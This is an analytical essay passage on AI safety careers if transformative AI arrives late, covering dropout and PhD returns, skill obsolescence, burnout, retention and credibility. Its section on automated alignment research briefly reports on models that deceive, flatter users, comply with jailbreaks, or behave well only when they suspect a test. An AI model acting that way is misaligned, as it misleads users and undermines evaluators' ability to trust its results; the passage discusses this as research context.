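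If every leaver had the same 2.7% chance of returning each year, about 42% would return within twenty years. The true share is probably lower, because the most motivated people go back early and those who remain are less likely to follow. People with at least two years of full-time study in the past decade returned at a higher rate, 7.5%, and 8.5% of those who returned earned a credential in their first year back, compared with 4.7% of all who returned.

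Most of the 37.8 million have less money and weaker academic records than someone who left Harvard or MIT. Both universities let students on ordinary leave return without competing for a place again, though longer absences involve more formalities. Nationally, only 34% of students who return to college go back to the institution they left. Students who left a selective university can probably return if they want to, but fewer will want to by age 30, when the remaining courses may cover things they already know.

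### The case for leaving, and whether it will last

The strongest reason to leave university early is a good job. A person who starts work at 20 has two more years of experience than a classmate who graduates at 22, and in a young field that can mean leading a team by 25. Ashworth and colleagues (2021) modelled how young American men chose between school and work, and found that researchers overstate the returns to education if they ignore who gains early work experience. High pay in AI strengthens the case for leaving. Someone who earns $300,000 in each of the two years they would have spent studying makes $600,000 before tax, enough to pay for finishing the degree later and to live on while doing so. People on fellowship stipends can't build up savings like that.

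Many American companies and several state governments have removed degree requirements from job advertisements, but hiring has changed much less. Researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute estimated in 2024 that the change had affected fewer than one in 700 of the previous year's hires. AI safety organisations such as MATS are more flexible about degrees than most employers, but that is of little use to someone who wants to leave the field for a government ministry or a university.

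AI may also make degrees more valuable as signals. Applicants without a degree often prove themselves with a coding project, an essay or a take-home test, but employers can no longer be sure who produced these. If most applicants can submit excellent work with AI's help, a degree from a demanding university may count for more. However, degrees have a similar weakness, since students can use AI for their coursework too. Employers can also respond with supervised tests, trial periods and calls to former colleagues. Lacking a degree is therefore a bigger worry for a 22-year-old with no references than for a 40-year-old whom many people in the field have worked with.

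### Skipping a PhD

Skipping a PhD costs little in earnings. Ferrer and Riddell found that in Canada a master's degree added another 8 to 10% to pay, but that credentials above a master's added little or nothing. A person who skips the PhD does lose several years of research training and an easier route to academic leadership.

A doctoral student has time to choose a hard problem, fail at it, and learn from a supervisor why it failed. These steps must happen in sequence, so extra money later cannot make up for lost years. Even an extended fellowship is too short for much of this work. The best place to learn depends on the subject. Someone who studies the largest AI models may learn more at a company that owns them, where experienced researchers also train junior staff. A mathematician, or an economist who advises governments, has fewer alternatives to a doctorate.

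Academic leadership is harder to replace. Professors supervise doctoral students, lead large research grants and decide what their departments teach. Someone who starts a PhD in 2025, finishes in 2031 and becomes a professor in 2033 could take one new student a year. If each student needs six years, seven will have finished by 2045. A field that has to grow several times over by then would need many supervisors. Most people with PhDs don't become professors, so the average loss from skipping the degree is much smaller than in this example.

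An unfinished bachelor's degree is more limiting than a skipped PhD. Someone who left university at 20 usually has to finish their first degree before they can apply for a PhD. A person who already has a bachelor's degree can start a PhD at 30 without anyone thinking it strange, though they will have less time left to use it.

### A student who leaves in 2025

A hypothetical American citizen leaves university in 2025, aged 20, after two years of computer science, to test models for a safety organisation. Twenty years later, transformative AI has still not arrived, and they apply to run the technical office of an agency that regulates AI. Their main rival is the same age but stayed at university, finished a bachelor's degree in 2027 and a PhD in 2033, and has worked for the 12 years since.

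If the post is a political appointment or a senior management role, the leaver is eligible. They have eight more years of full-time work than their rival and may have led larger teams, and a selection panel has little reason to care about exams from 2025. Some panels will still prefer the PhD, especially if the office has to defend its technical judgements in court or before a legislature. If the agency classifies the post as a computer scientist position, the leaver is ineligible however good their record is. If the agency promotes only its own scientists, the leaver won't be among them, because the degree rule would have kept them from being hired in their twenties.

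The leaver could have returned to their degree in 2030, when they were 25 and the predicted crisis had not come. They had two years of study left. Studying full-time would have cost $240,000 in lost salary, at $120,000 a year, plus tuition. Part-time study would have cost less in lost pay but taken longer. Either way, they would have had the degree more than ten years before applying. If they started those two years at 40, they would finish too late for this vacancy.

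## How quickly do skills learned for today's AI systems lose their value?

By 2045, most of what people learned in the 2020s about particular AI models will probably be useless, whether they learned it in a fellowship or during a doctorate. People who keep working with new systems will have replaced much of that knowledge. Evidence from an earlier technology boom suggests that they may still face a lasting but fairly small disadvantage. Automation is harder to predict and could harm them more, because AI agents can already do some kinds of safety research.

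### General skills, specific skills and a yearly rate of loss

Economists call a person's knowledge and abilities human capital. It is general if it is useful in many jobs, like statistics or clear writing, and specific if it helps only with one employer or one technology, like knowing the commands of a particular testing program. Specific skills are often useful sooner, because a new employee can use them on the first day, but they are more likely to become obsolete. A skill can become obsolete without being forgotten, as when someone remembers perfectly how to use a tool that nobody runs any more.

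The simplest way to describe obsolescence is as a fixed yearly rate. If a skill loses a share d of its value each year, then

value after t years = starting value × (1 − d)^t

A skill that loses 10% of its value a year keeps about 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty. At 5% a year, it keeps about 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. Over the three years of a short-horizon role, even a skill that loses 10% a year keeps about 73% of its value, so someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 can reasonably ignore obsolescence.

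Most people have both general skills and skills specific to today's AI systems. Suppose specific knowledge loses 10% of its value a year while general knowledge keeps its value. A researcher who starts with 80 units of specific knowledge and 20 of general knowledge would have about 30 units left after twenty years. One who starts with 40 specific and 60 general would have about 65. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who look equally capable in 2026 could differ greatly twenty years later, even if they trained for the same length of time.

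### French workers who joined the dot-com boom

The closest long-run evidence comes from *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019), which studied skilled workers in France who took their first full-time job between 1998 and 2001. The share of new skilled workers who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17% before the boom to 31%, then fell to 19% after it.

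Hombert and Matray used pay records that French employers must file, covering 1994 to 2015. The records follow people born in October of even-numbered years from job to job in the private sector. They compared newcomers in ICT with newcomers in other industries who started in the same years, adjusting for sex, age and broad occupation. The ICT group earned about 5% more at entry, but 2.5% less by 2006 and about 6% less by 2015. Their total earnings over the period were about 4% lower, a loss of roughly €18,000.

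The latest version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026, Atlanta Fed), again finds sizeable long-term losses. Hombert still puts the long-run gap at 6% on his website. The new version also finds that, during the boom, a disproportionate share of financing went to firms whose workers later had the largest declines in productivity. Working for a well-funded firm therefore did not protect workers, and the same may be true of people who learn their skills at a well-funded AI company.

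Hombert and Matray found that pay growth in ICT fell by similar amounts throughout the range of workers, by 10.5% near the bottom and 12.1% at the 75th percentile. If high pay had attracted weaker candidates whose limits employers noticed only after the boom, pay growth should have fallen most among the workers who did worst. They also found the same pattern of early gains and later losses among people who had entered ICT between 1994 and 1996, too early to have chosen it because of the boom. These workers earned 6.7% more than their peers at the peak of the boom and 6.2% less by 2015.

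The crash that followed doesn't explain the loss either. If it had permanently reduced demand for ICT workers, later entrants should have suffered too, but those who started between 2003 and 2005 earned 2.2% less than their peers at first and had caught up by 2015. Boom entrants were more likely than others to move to a lower-paid job within four years, but that explains at most 0.7 of the 10.5 percentage points of missing pay growth. Even those who still worked for their first employer in 2015 had fallen about 8 points behind. They were also no less likely to become managers.

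Obsolescence fits the remaining evidence best. Only people who started in technical occupations fell behind in pay, while the pay of ICT managers grew about as fast as that of managers elsewhere. The loss was also larger in firms and industries with more technical staff. The likely reason is that programming languages, software and equipment changed quickly during the boom, while managing staff and budgets changed much less. However, the study measured pay, not skills, so it supports obsolescence mainly by ruling out other explanations.

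The data also leave out anyone who moved abroad. If the most successful French engineers went to California, the study overstates the loss. Tracking changes in each worker's own pay gave almost the same result, but that method also misses what the emigrants earned abroad.

### Why experience does not protect technical workers

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) measures how quickly skill requirements change by comparing American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 for the same occupation, employer and city. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had not existed in 2007 or had been 20 times rarer then. The share was under 20% in education and law. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill, such as the animation software Adobe Flash, that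 had disappeared or become five times rarer by 2019.

In most occupations, employers ask for fewer new skills from experienced applicants than from beginners. In computing and engineering, about 41% of job advertisements at every level of experience asked for a new skill, including those that required 12 or more years. A safety researcher who applies for a senior technical post in 2045 can therefore expect to need skills that did not exist when they entered the field.

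Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence:

earnings in year t = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − d)^(t − 1)

Here w is the wage per unit of skill, H is what a person learned in education, a is what they learn each year at work, and d is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose H is 100, a is 20 and w is 1. If 2% of tasks change each year, earnings reach about 334 in the 21st year. If 10% change, earnings peak at about 118 in the fifth and sixth years and fall to 61 by the 21st.

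This formula undervalues the knowledge of people who keep learning, because it reduces everything a person knows, including what they learned last year, by all the change since their career began. If each lesson instead loses 10% of its value a year, starting when the person learns it, the same worker has about 188 units in the 21st year, compared with 12 for someone who stops learning at the start. For people who stay in technical work, the main harm from obsolescence is that they spend time replacing old knowledge instead of adding to it.

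Graduates in computer science, engineering and business have their largest pay advantage over other graduates when they start work, and it then shrinks quickly. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018, working-paper version) estimates that the advantage falls by more than half in the first decade for applied degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). These graduates' pay still rises, but other graduates' pay rises faster. Their degrees remain valuable in the long run, though less so than their starting salaries suggest.

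Some people adapt with little loss. When Apple announced that it would no longer support Flash, demand for Flash programmers fell quickly, but their wages did not suffer because they soon learned other technical skills (Horton and Tambe, cited in Deming and Noray). The French workers may have done worse because a decade of rapid change across a whole industry is harder to recover from than the loss of one tool.

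These studies offer little evidence on whether hurried training is worse than patient training. In the French data, 83% of the skilled newcomers with available education records had at least a five-year degree, and adjusting for education didn't change the size of the loss. Long study evidently did not protect most of them from it. The short-timeline and patiently trained cohorts would both work in a fast-changing technical field, so much of the 6% could apply to both.

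Pay is also a poor measure of the value of research. A researcher who shows in 2026 that a widely used test for deception is unreliable may prevent a serious mistake, even if nobody uses the test by 2030 and no employer pays for knowledge of it. Hombert and Matray (2020) similarly allow, in *Beware of tech bubbles*, that the dot-com boom may have made the economy more productive, although the talented people who contributed to it did not benefit.

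### Which parts of AI safety training will last

No one seems to have measured how quickly the contents of AI safety courses go out of date, so the order in the table is a judgement about how closely each skill depends on present systems. Deming and Noray's index of skill change offers some indirect support for this order. Based on the jobs that graduates take, the index is 4.06 for computer science and 2.85 for mathematics and statistics, compared with an average of 3.01 across all jobs.

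The last three columns correspond to the three routes to late arrival.

| Skill | What it depends on | Value in 2045 after a stall | After slow spread | After a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tooling (software for testing models) | Particular models and programs | Very low | Low | Low |
| Interpretability of transformers | The present architecture | High until a new approach arrives, then low | High if transformers remain in use | High if transformers remain in use |
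| Security | Current software, but also lasting principles | Medium to high | High with regular practice | High with regular practice |
| Experimental design and statistics | Very little | High | High | High |
| Writing | Almost nothing | High | High | High |

The value of interpretability depends most on the route. During a stall, knowledge of transformers keeps its value until a new architecture replaces them, then loses most of it within a few years. A steady yearly rate of loss describes this badly. If there is a 5% chance each year that something replaces transformers, then after twenty years there is a 36% chance that the knowledge is as useful as ever and a 64% chance that it is nearly worthless. The average is the same as for a steady loss of 5% a year, but the knowledge of everyone who specialised in transformers would lose its value at the same time, leaving the field with few people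 ready to study the new systems.

Specialists would fare better if AI spread slowly, because they would stay in demand for as long as hospitals and banks relied on transformers. The tools for testing models would still change, as business software usually does, but regular users could learn each new version without much trouble.

A deliberate slowdown could make interpretability skills lose their value either more slowly or more quickly. A limit on the computing power that companies may use for training might keep today's architecture in use, but it might also push researchers to find more efficient designs, which would make knowledge of transformers obsolete sooner. Security skills would probably gain value, because governments would need to protect existing models from theft and check that nobody was secretly training larger ones.

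The rows of the table overlap in practice. Interpretability researchers often change one part of a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. This method and the linear algebra behind it would work on many possible architectures. A researcher who understands why the method works will therefore keep more of the value of their training than one who has only learned to run a particular software package. Someone who has built several evaluations may also have learned how a test can mislead, and that knowledge will stay useful for longer than the code they wrote.

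People who take short courses lose little even when the contents become obsolete. The ARENA course, for example, takes five weeks. A doctorate on the internal workings of transformers takes far longer and could become just as obsolete. Patient training helps only if people spend some of the extra time on general subjects. The short-timeline cohort therefore loses mostly by skipping those subjects, such as the advanced statistics that Jurković later found he needed. Catching up in their thirties would leave them fewer years to use what they learned.

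### When AI agents can do the work

A skill can also lose value because a machine does the work more cheaply, even if the technology the skill applies to has not changed. This can happen without transformative AI, since AI agents in 2026 can already do some of junior safety researchers' work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested AI agents on ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed ways to train a model further and the data to use, aiming to improve its results on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

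Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten alignment failures. The methods also worked on a benchmark that the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

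The comparison with humans is limited because the 85% and 20% figures cover only one of the ten failures and come from the company that sells the agents. Anthropic's technical post describes the human baseline as "ideas from experienced researchers", which may be a weaker baseline than the work of a team that spends months on its own experiments.

People had also already identified every failure and built public tests for it, so the agents had scores to improve. Some of the hardest work in AI safety is working out what to measure. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could get a perfect score and still be dangerous. The extra checks make it less likely that the methods merely exploited quirks of the benchmarks, but they don't show that agents can discover a failure nobody has described.

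*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with minimal human help. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on the open problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers. The lead researchers of both *A3* and the August study were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so people in short-horizon roles are helping to automate the research that such roles teach.

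Statistics and writing hardly depend on transformers, but they look less safe because agents can do a lot of both. The August results suggest that agents do best on tasks where success can be scored. Running evaluations and adjusting training data are therefore highly exposed to automation, while deciding whether an evaluation measures the right thing is less so. Statistical knowledge would still help a researcher judge an agent's experiment, even if the researcher no longer ran the analysis. A team might need fewer people for this work, or it might take on more projects and need just as many.

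A stall in AI progress would not undo this automation, because people would keep the agents of 2026 and have almost two decades to find better ways to use them. Researchers who took the slower route through a doctorate would face the same agents when they finished. Automation therefore lowers the value of some skills in both cohorts, and it matters who had the chance to develop good judgement before agents took over the routine work.

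Junior researchers learn partly by doing such work. *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi and Blanco, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn on the job, some later become managers, and firms choose how many tasks to automate. Some of these economies can settle into either a high-learning or a low-learning state. Cheaper automation makes people better off in the high-learning state, but it can push an economy in the low-learning state into a trap where people acquire too little skill. The result is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on research careers.

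If something similar happens in AI safety, the short-timeline cohort may have been lucky in its timing. Its earliest members ran experiments by hand, before AI agents could run them. Someone who enters the field after finishing a doctorate in 2031 might have had little of that practice, unless their supervisor insisted on it.

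## How many would still be working in the 2040s, and in what condition?

Of every 1,000 people who entered AI safety in the mid-2020s, perhaps 150 to 350 would still be working in it in the mid-2040s. This is a rough guess, because the field is too young to have data on twenty-year careers, and the best data cover only the first few years. Many of those remaining would have experienced burnout at some point, and some might still be moving between temporary posts.

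### Burnout in 2026

The most detailed evidence on how people are coping comes from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes self-improvement tools. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July. Respondents worked on problems such as extinction risk, AI and animal welfare, and picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list. The median respondent picked six. Trouble switching off after work affected 68%, imposter syndrome 60%, and some experience of burnout 59%. 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of such difficulties, and 52% said the difficulties made their work at least moderately less effective.

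Very few appeared to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg also noted that burnout means different things to different people, from losing motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% does not measure how many could no longer do their jobs. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the episode, had spoken to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). She summarised what they told her: people often feel a kind of high when they first take up the problem, and some then develop a chronic, low-level sense of emergency, in which they keep checking the news and feel unable to slow down.

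The sample was small. Rodriguez (2026) puts it at about 80 people, while Greenberg gave a range of 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people stopped partway through. A random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on the burnout figure, and this sample was not random. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation to a survey about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had experienced them. The invitation also included people who no longer did such work, but those who had left the field completely were less likely to see it.

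The survey invitation covered climate change and global health as well as AI safety, and Greenberg's figures combine all the causes, so the burnout rate in AI safety alone could be well below 59% or above it. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years, so the survey provides little evidence about how people cope with a second decade.

### Catastrophic stakes or insecure work

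Observers disagree about why strain is so common. Some blame the moral weight of the work. People who think their project may help prevent human extinction find it hard to justify an evening off, even after a short day. A senior program manager gave this explanation to the participant in Constellation's summer residency who had seen another resident burn out and return towards a more conventional path. The participant thought workload alone could not explain the burnout. The other resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and living among others in the field made that harder.

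Others blame ordinary features of insecure, competitive work. In a forum discussion of the survey, one commenter used an AI model to find studies of early-career academics and compared the survey's results with those studies.

| Problem | Clearer Thinking survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% have difficulty | 78% of PhD students rank work–life balance among their top five concerns |
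| Imposter feelings | 60% have them | 42% of PhD students in an Australian study have them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry about their work | 17% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms |
| Leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs have considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The commenter suspected that people in AI safety favour the moral explanation partly because it is flattering. It attributes their distress to the importance of their work, when long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of it.

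The two columns measure different things. A student can rank work–life balance as a concern without having trouble switching off, and worrying about work is far more common than clinical anxiety. The academic figures also come from separate studies with different methods. They cannot show that AI safety is exactly as stressful as academia, but they make it harder to argue that AI safety's problems are unusual.

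A critic drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Academia has low pay, too few posts for its PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed, the critic argued, the nature of the work must be part of the reason. That would follow if everyone in the field had a secure job. Permanent staff at well-funded organisations do, but people who move between programs of three to six months do not, and there must be many of them, because there are several fellowship places for each new post. A postdoc's contract usually lasts at least a year, so early careers in AI safety may be less secure than academic ones, even where the stipends are higher.

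Both explanations are probably partly right, and the causes may reinforce each other. Someone who believes the next three years are decisive is more willing to live on a four-month grant, and a manager who believes the same has less reason to fix bad working conditions. In another forum discussion, one person attributed the burnout they had seen to high expectations combined with little power, management or resources. Another had heard people defend leaving these conditions alone by saying that AI risk is an emergency and managers' time is too valuable. In 2026, the residency participant noticed that some senior people were remarkably effective in a crisis but much less reliable at ordinary follow-through, and that their junior colleagues did not always know what was expected of them.

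A better test would ask AI safety workers in permanent jobs and those on short grants the same questions. If moral weight is the main cause of strain, the two groups should be about equally strained. If insecurity matters more, the people on grants should be clearly worse off. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### When the date passes

The two explanations also predict different outcomes in the early 2030s if transformative AI has not arrived and most forecasts have moved to the 2040s. If fear of imminent catastrophe causes the strain, the strain should ease once catastrophe seems further off. People could take holidays without feeling that they were wasting the last years that matter.

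But that fear is also why many people do the work. Another commenter on the survey pointed out that people change careers and work hard because they think the stakes are high, and become anxious for the same reason. Relief might therefore lead many people to leave around the missed date, especially those who had tolerated poor conditions because they expected them to be brief. Rodriguez mentioned that people in these fields can believe their work is extremely important and still worry that they are wrong about AI and wasting their careers, a worry that would be harder to dismiss after a missed date.

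Forecasts might also slip by only a few years at a time. Someone who in 2030 expects transformative AI by 2033, and in 2033 expects it by 2036, could spend two decades in a state of emergency that was supposed to last five years. They might keep postponing personal decisions too. According to Rodriguez, some people who work on these problems are deciding whether to delay having children or not have them at all, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. She gave no figures on how common this is. For those who do wait, a forecast that keeps slipping could do more harm than one that is clearly wrong.

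If insecure work is the main cause, people would feel little relief when the predicted date for transformative AI passed without it. Short contracts would probably become harder to bear as people aged, because a gap between grants is a bigger problem for a 35-year-old with children than for a 24-year-old in shared housing. People would then leave gradually, as they gave up waiting for a permanent post, rather than all at once.

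The number of permanent posts would depend on why transformative AI was delayed. Slow adoption of AI would create steady jobs, while a stall in progress could reduce funding just as the cohort reached the age when people most want stability.

### How many fellows stay in the field

Few people do a series of fellowships, according to the dataset of 647 fellowship alumni, which one researcher compiled mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Of these alumni, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done a later one. The share who did a later one varied widely between programs, and was 20.2% for ERA, a research fellowship, and 6.9% for MATS.

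A second fellowship can mean that the first one didn't lead to a job, but students also often do several internships before choosing a career. The dataset does not distinguish between the two cases.

In a quick check of the same alumni, about 80% appeared to be still working in AI safety. The compiler used AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety, and called the result only a rough guide. The figure is probably too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to list an old AI safety fellowship, and the profiles cover only an estimated third to half of all alumni. For example, the dataset includes only 218 people from MATS, which had reported 446 alumni.

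*Applying to MATS* gives the same figure for the program's own alumni, about 80% of whom work directly in AI safety or security. According to another MATS notice for that application round, the figure covers people who finished before 2025. In an earlier MATS survey, in 2024, 72 alumni responded, or 46% of those who had taken part in the first four programs. Of the respondents, 78% were still working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

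More than half of the alumni did not answer the survey. If all the non-respondents had left the field, only 36% of alumni would have remained, and if none had left, 90% would have. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have moved on are usually less willing to fill in a survey from their old program, so the 78% of respondents still in the field is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for all alumni.

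A 2025 survey of MATS alumni, with 123 respondents, doesn't help much. MATS warns that mostly engaged and successful alumni responded, and treats the results as an upper bound. The reported share working at AI safety organisations is also inconsistent, at 83% or more for every cohort in a table but "50–80%+" in the accompanying text.

The 29% who worked independently count as retained, even though most of them probably had no employer. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed up 18 of the 36 fellows in one extension about five months after it ended and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programs, and three (17%) had no paid position. Most had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and managed it. The percentages are very imprecise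 with only 18 people, but they show that full-time work in the field often came without a lasting post.

Most of the fellows who considered independent research were worried about its stability. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had tried living on short-term grants, which they now found too stressful. A retention survey records only whether a person is in the field on the day they answer, so it counts a permanent employee and someone on their fourth grant the same way. The person on grants is much more likely to have left by the next survey.

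### Twenty years of exits

If the same share of the remaining cohort leaves each year and nobody returns, the cohort shrinks at a constant rate, just as a skill can lose a fixed share of its value each year. The table shows how many of 1,000 entrants would remain.

| Share leaving each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 774 | 599 | 358 |
| 10% | 590 | 349 | 122 |
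| 15% | 444 | 197 | 39 |

MATS's 80% figure gives a rough idea of how quickly people leave the field. Its alumni from before 2025 had finished, on average, perhaps two or three years before the count. If 80% remain after two years, about 11% leave each year, and if 80% remain after three, about 7% do. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because people who have left are less likely to answer such surveys.

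Evidence from related groups suggests a similar or slightly higher rate of departure. An analysis of the effective altruism movement's own 2018 survey suggested that about 60% of people were still involved after four or five years, which implies that 10 to 12% left each year. Researchers who tracked publications in astronomy, ecology and robotics found that half of the scientists who entered in the 1960s had left after about 35 years, while half of those who entered around 2010 had left after only about five, a loss of about 13% a year. Most of these scientists had trained slowly, in universities, so slow training does not guarantee a long research career. However, people who stop publishing may still use their training in industry, and people who stop attending effective altruism events may still work in AI safety.

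Assuming that people leave at a constant rate can greatly overstate long-run losses, because people who have stayed for several years are usually less likely to leave. American government statisticians followed public school teachers who started in the 2007–08 school year. In their second year, 10% were no longer teaching. If another 10% of those remaining had left each year, 34% would have been gone by the fifth year. The actual figure was 17%, partly because some of those who left had come back.

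Exit rates can fall even if nobody becomes more committed. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 entrants are only trying out the field and have a 20% chance of leaving each year, while the other 500 are well suited to it and have a 3% chance. In the first year, 115 people leave, or 11.5%. After twenty years, 278 people would remain, all but about six of them from the well-suited half. Someone who assumed that the first-year rate would continue would expect only 87. Much of the early attrition in AI safety may come from people who were trying out the field, since fellowships exist partly to let people find out whether the work suits them.

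All the retention figures for AI safety come from years when many people expected transformative AI soon and funding was growing, so they don't measure how many would leave if a predicted date passed without it. If 30% of the remaining people left in a single wave in the early 2030s, the figures in the table's last column would fall to 251, 85 and 27, and the 278 people in the two-group example would fall to 195.

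### People who leave, and people who come back

The table also treats every departure as permanent. If 10% of the people in the field leave each year and 2% of those who have left return, 231 of the original 1,000 would be working in AI safety after twenty years, compared with 122 if nobody returned. The 2% is an assumption, and the real share would probably shrink as people settled into other careers. Returning technical researchers would also have to catch up with systems that had changed while they were away. Returns and falling exit rates could raise the total well above 122, while a wave of departures would reduce it. A range of 150 to 350 seems reasonable.

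If 150 to 350 of every 1,000 people were still working in the field, about 165 to 385 would remain of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff that McAleese estimated for 2025. If the field had grown sixfold by 2045, it would have one of these veterans for every 17 to 40 people. There could be enough of them to run the main organisations, but probably too few to mentor every junior researcher unless people who entered in the 2030s did much of the teaching.

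People who leave the field permanently can still be useful. A former fellow may join a ministry and recognise a company's bad safety arguments, or advise a bank on which AI systems to trust. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics but still thought about alignment in their spare time. Many veterans of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, likewise remained politically active in other work. But some people who leave may take jobs that undermine the field's aims. Three alumni of MATS's early programs reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. That is a small number, and some people in AI safety would argue that having colleagues in such posts helps.

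How much people can do after leaving also depends on the state they are in when they go. One person from the effective altruism movement described in a survey response a career change that went badly. They were unhappy and unproductive for years but carried on, partly because many people they knew were also suffering and still working. When they tried to return to their old career, working with children, they could no longer do it as well. The family support they had counted on if things went wrong was also no longer available. This is a single account of an unusually bad experience, but it shows how burnout can damage the fallback options that make a risky career seem reasonable.

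### What helps people stay

Good management matters much more over twenty years than over three. Suppose better managers and steadier contracts cut the share of people leaving each year from 10% to 8%. After three years, 779 of 1,000 entrants would remain instead of 729, a gain of 7%. After twenty years, 189 would remain instead of 122, a gain of 55%. An organisation that expects transformative AI by 2030 therefore has little reason to invest in keeping its staff for the long term. The patiently trained cohort would probably have worked for employers with more reason to do so, which may be one of its larger advantages. The size of that advantage is unknown because nobody has measured how much better management and steadier contracts would improve retention in AI safety.

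MATS offers some encouraging evidence. Fellows in the 2024 extension met regularly with research managers, who helped them plan projects, solve problems with mentors and stay motivated. Most found this very helpful, and nobody dropped out. But every fellow received the support, so there was no comparison group, and four months is too short to judge retention.

The evidence on psychological support is even thinner. The organisers of one peer-support program, which uses cognitive behavioural therapy, estimate from earlier cohorts' results that it can make participants more productive by four to eight hours a week. This estimate doesn't measure how long people stay in the field. A shortage of therapists may not be the main obstacle to getting help. A coach in the effective altruism community counted 80 providers in one directory but had received only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences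 in nearly five years. People may not know about the help, or may feel that they cannot spare the time for it.

Studies of other professions are more rigorous. Among the new American teachers in one study, 86% of those assigned a mentor in their first year were still teaching in their fifth, compared with 71% of those without one. But schools that assign mentors may also be better places to work. A large randomised trial avoided this problem by giving some new teachers intensive mentoring and others their district's usual support, and found no significant effect on retention. This suggests that the 15-point gap overstates the effect of mentoring, though it does not show that mentoring is useless, because the comparison group also had some help.

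Changing the work may reduce burnout more than teaching people to cope with it. A 2017 review of controlled studies found that interventions slightly reduced burnout among doctors on average. Changes hospitals and clinics made to the work, such as to schedules and workload, had larger effects than programs for individual doctors, such as mindfulness training. The studies did not measure whether doctors stayed in medicine.

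No one seems to have tested whether stable contracts keep people in AI safety, but MATS's decision to fund its own extensions could provide some evidence. Researchers could check whether recent fellows are more likely than earlier ones to still be in the field five years after finishing. They would have to allow for tougher selection, since MATS has recently accepted only 4 to 7% of applicants, down from about 15% around 2024. Year-long extensions would also be weak evidence about the effect of a permanent job.

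## Would a missed date cost the field its credibility?

If transformative AI didn't arrive by the predicted date, the AI safety field would probably lose some influence for several years, mostly among politicians and officials who already disliked its proposals. The loss need not go much further, because AI systems have already caused some of the kinds of trouble the field warned about. But junior researchers who never predicted a date could lose influence too, and they would have few ways to defend themselves against the criticism.

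### The fear of crying wolf

In 2023, prominent scientists and company heads were signing public warnings about AI, and governments had begun to respond. One researcher who worried about existential risk thought this success might have come too early. They expected dangerous AI to take perhaps 15 to 40 years, but their colleagues outside the field seemed to think it was close.

If the researcher was right about the date, the public will spend the following years living with the ordinary benefits and harms of AI. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 will look a little silly, the way *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources, looks to many people now. Political leaders who staked their reputations on the warning will be embarrassed. The real danger will then start to grow, and the field will need those leaders again when its warnings have become harder to believe.

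One reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing very impressive things by 2033 and people would expect more, so few would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. The researcher called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader thought AI would noticeably affect the public even if research stopped, because companies had barely begun to apply existing AI.

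A third reader thought that impressive AI would make matters worse. People who benefit from a technology every day and see no catastrophe tend to conclude that it is safe. They may decide that the "doomers" nearly deprived them of something wonderful. The reader expected any public backlash to be about job losses and misinformation, and doubted that it would make AI safer. There is some sign of opposition on other grounds. *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (Goldman, 2025) mentions Catholic, evangelical and Baptist leaders who have urged caution about AI, partly because of its effects on families. People like these could support regulation in 2035 without believing that AI might take over.

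How a missed date would hurt the field's credibility depends on why transformative AI is late. After a technical stall, the warnings would look most foolish, because even the optimists' promises would have failed. If AI spread slowly through the economy, the main problem would be that hospitals and banks had used it for years without incident. After a deliberate slowdown, the field couldn't prove that it had prevented anything, and critics could blame the field for cures and growth that never came.

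### The search for failed predictions

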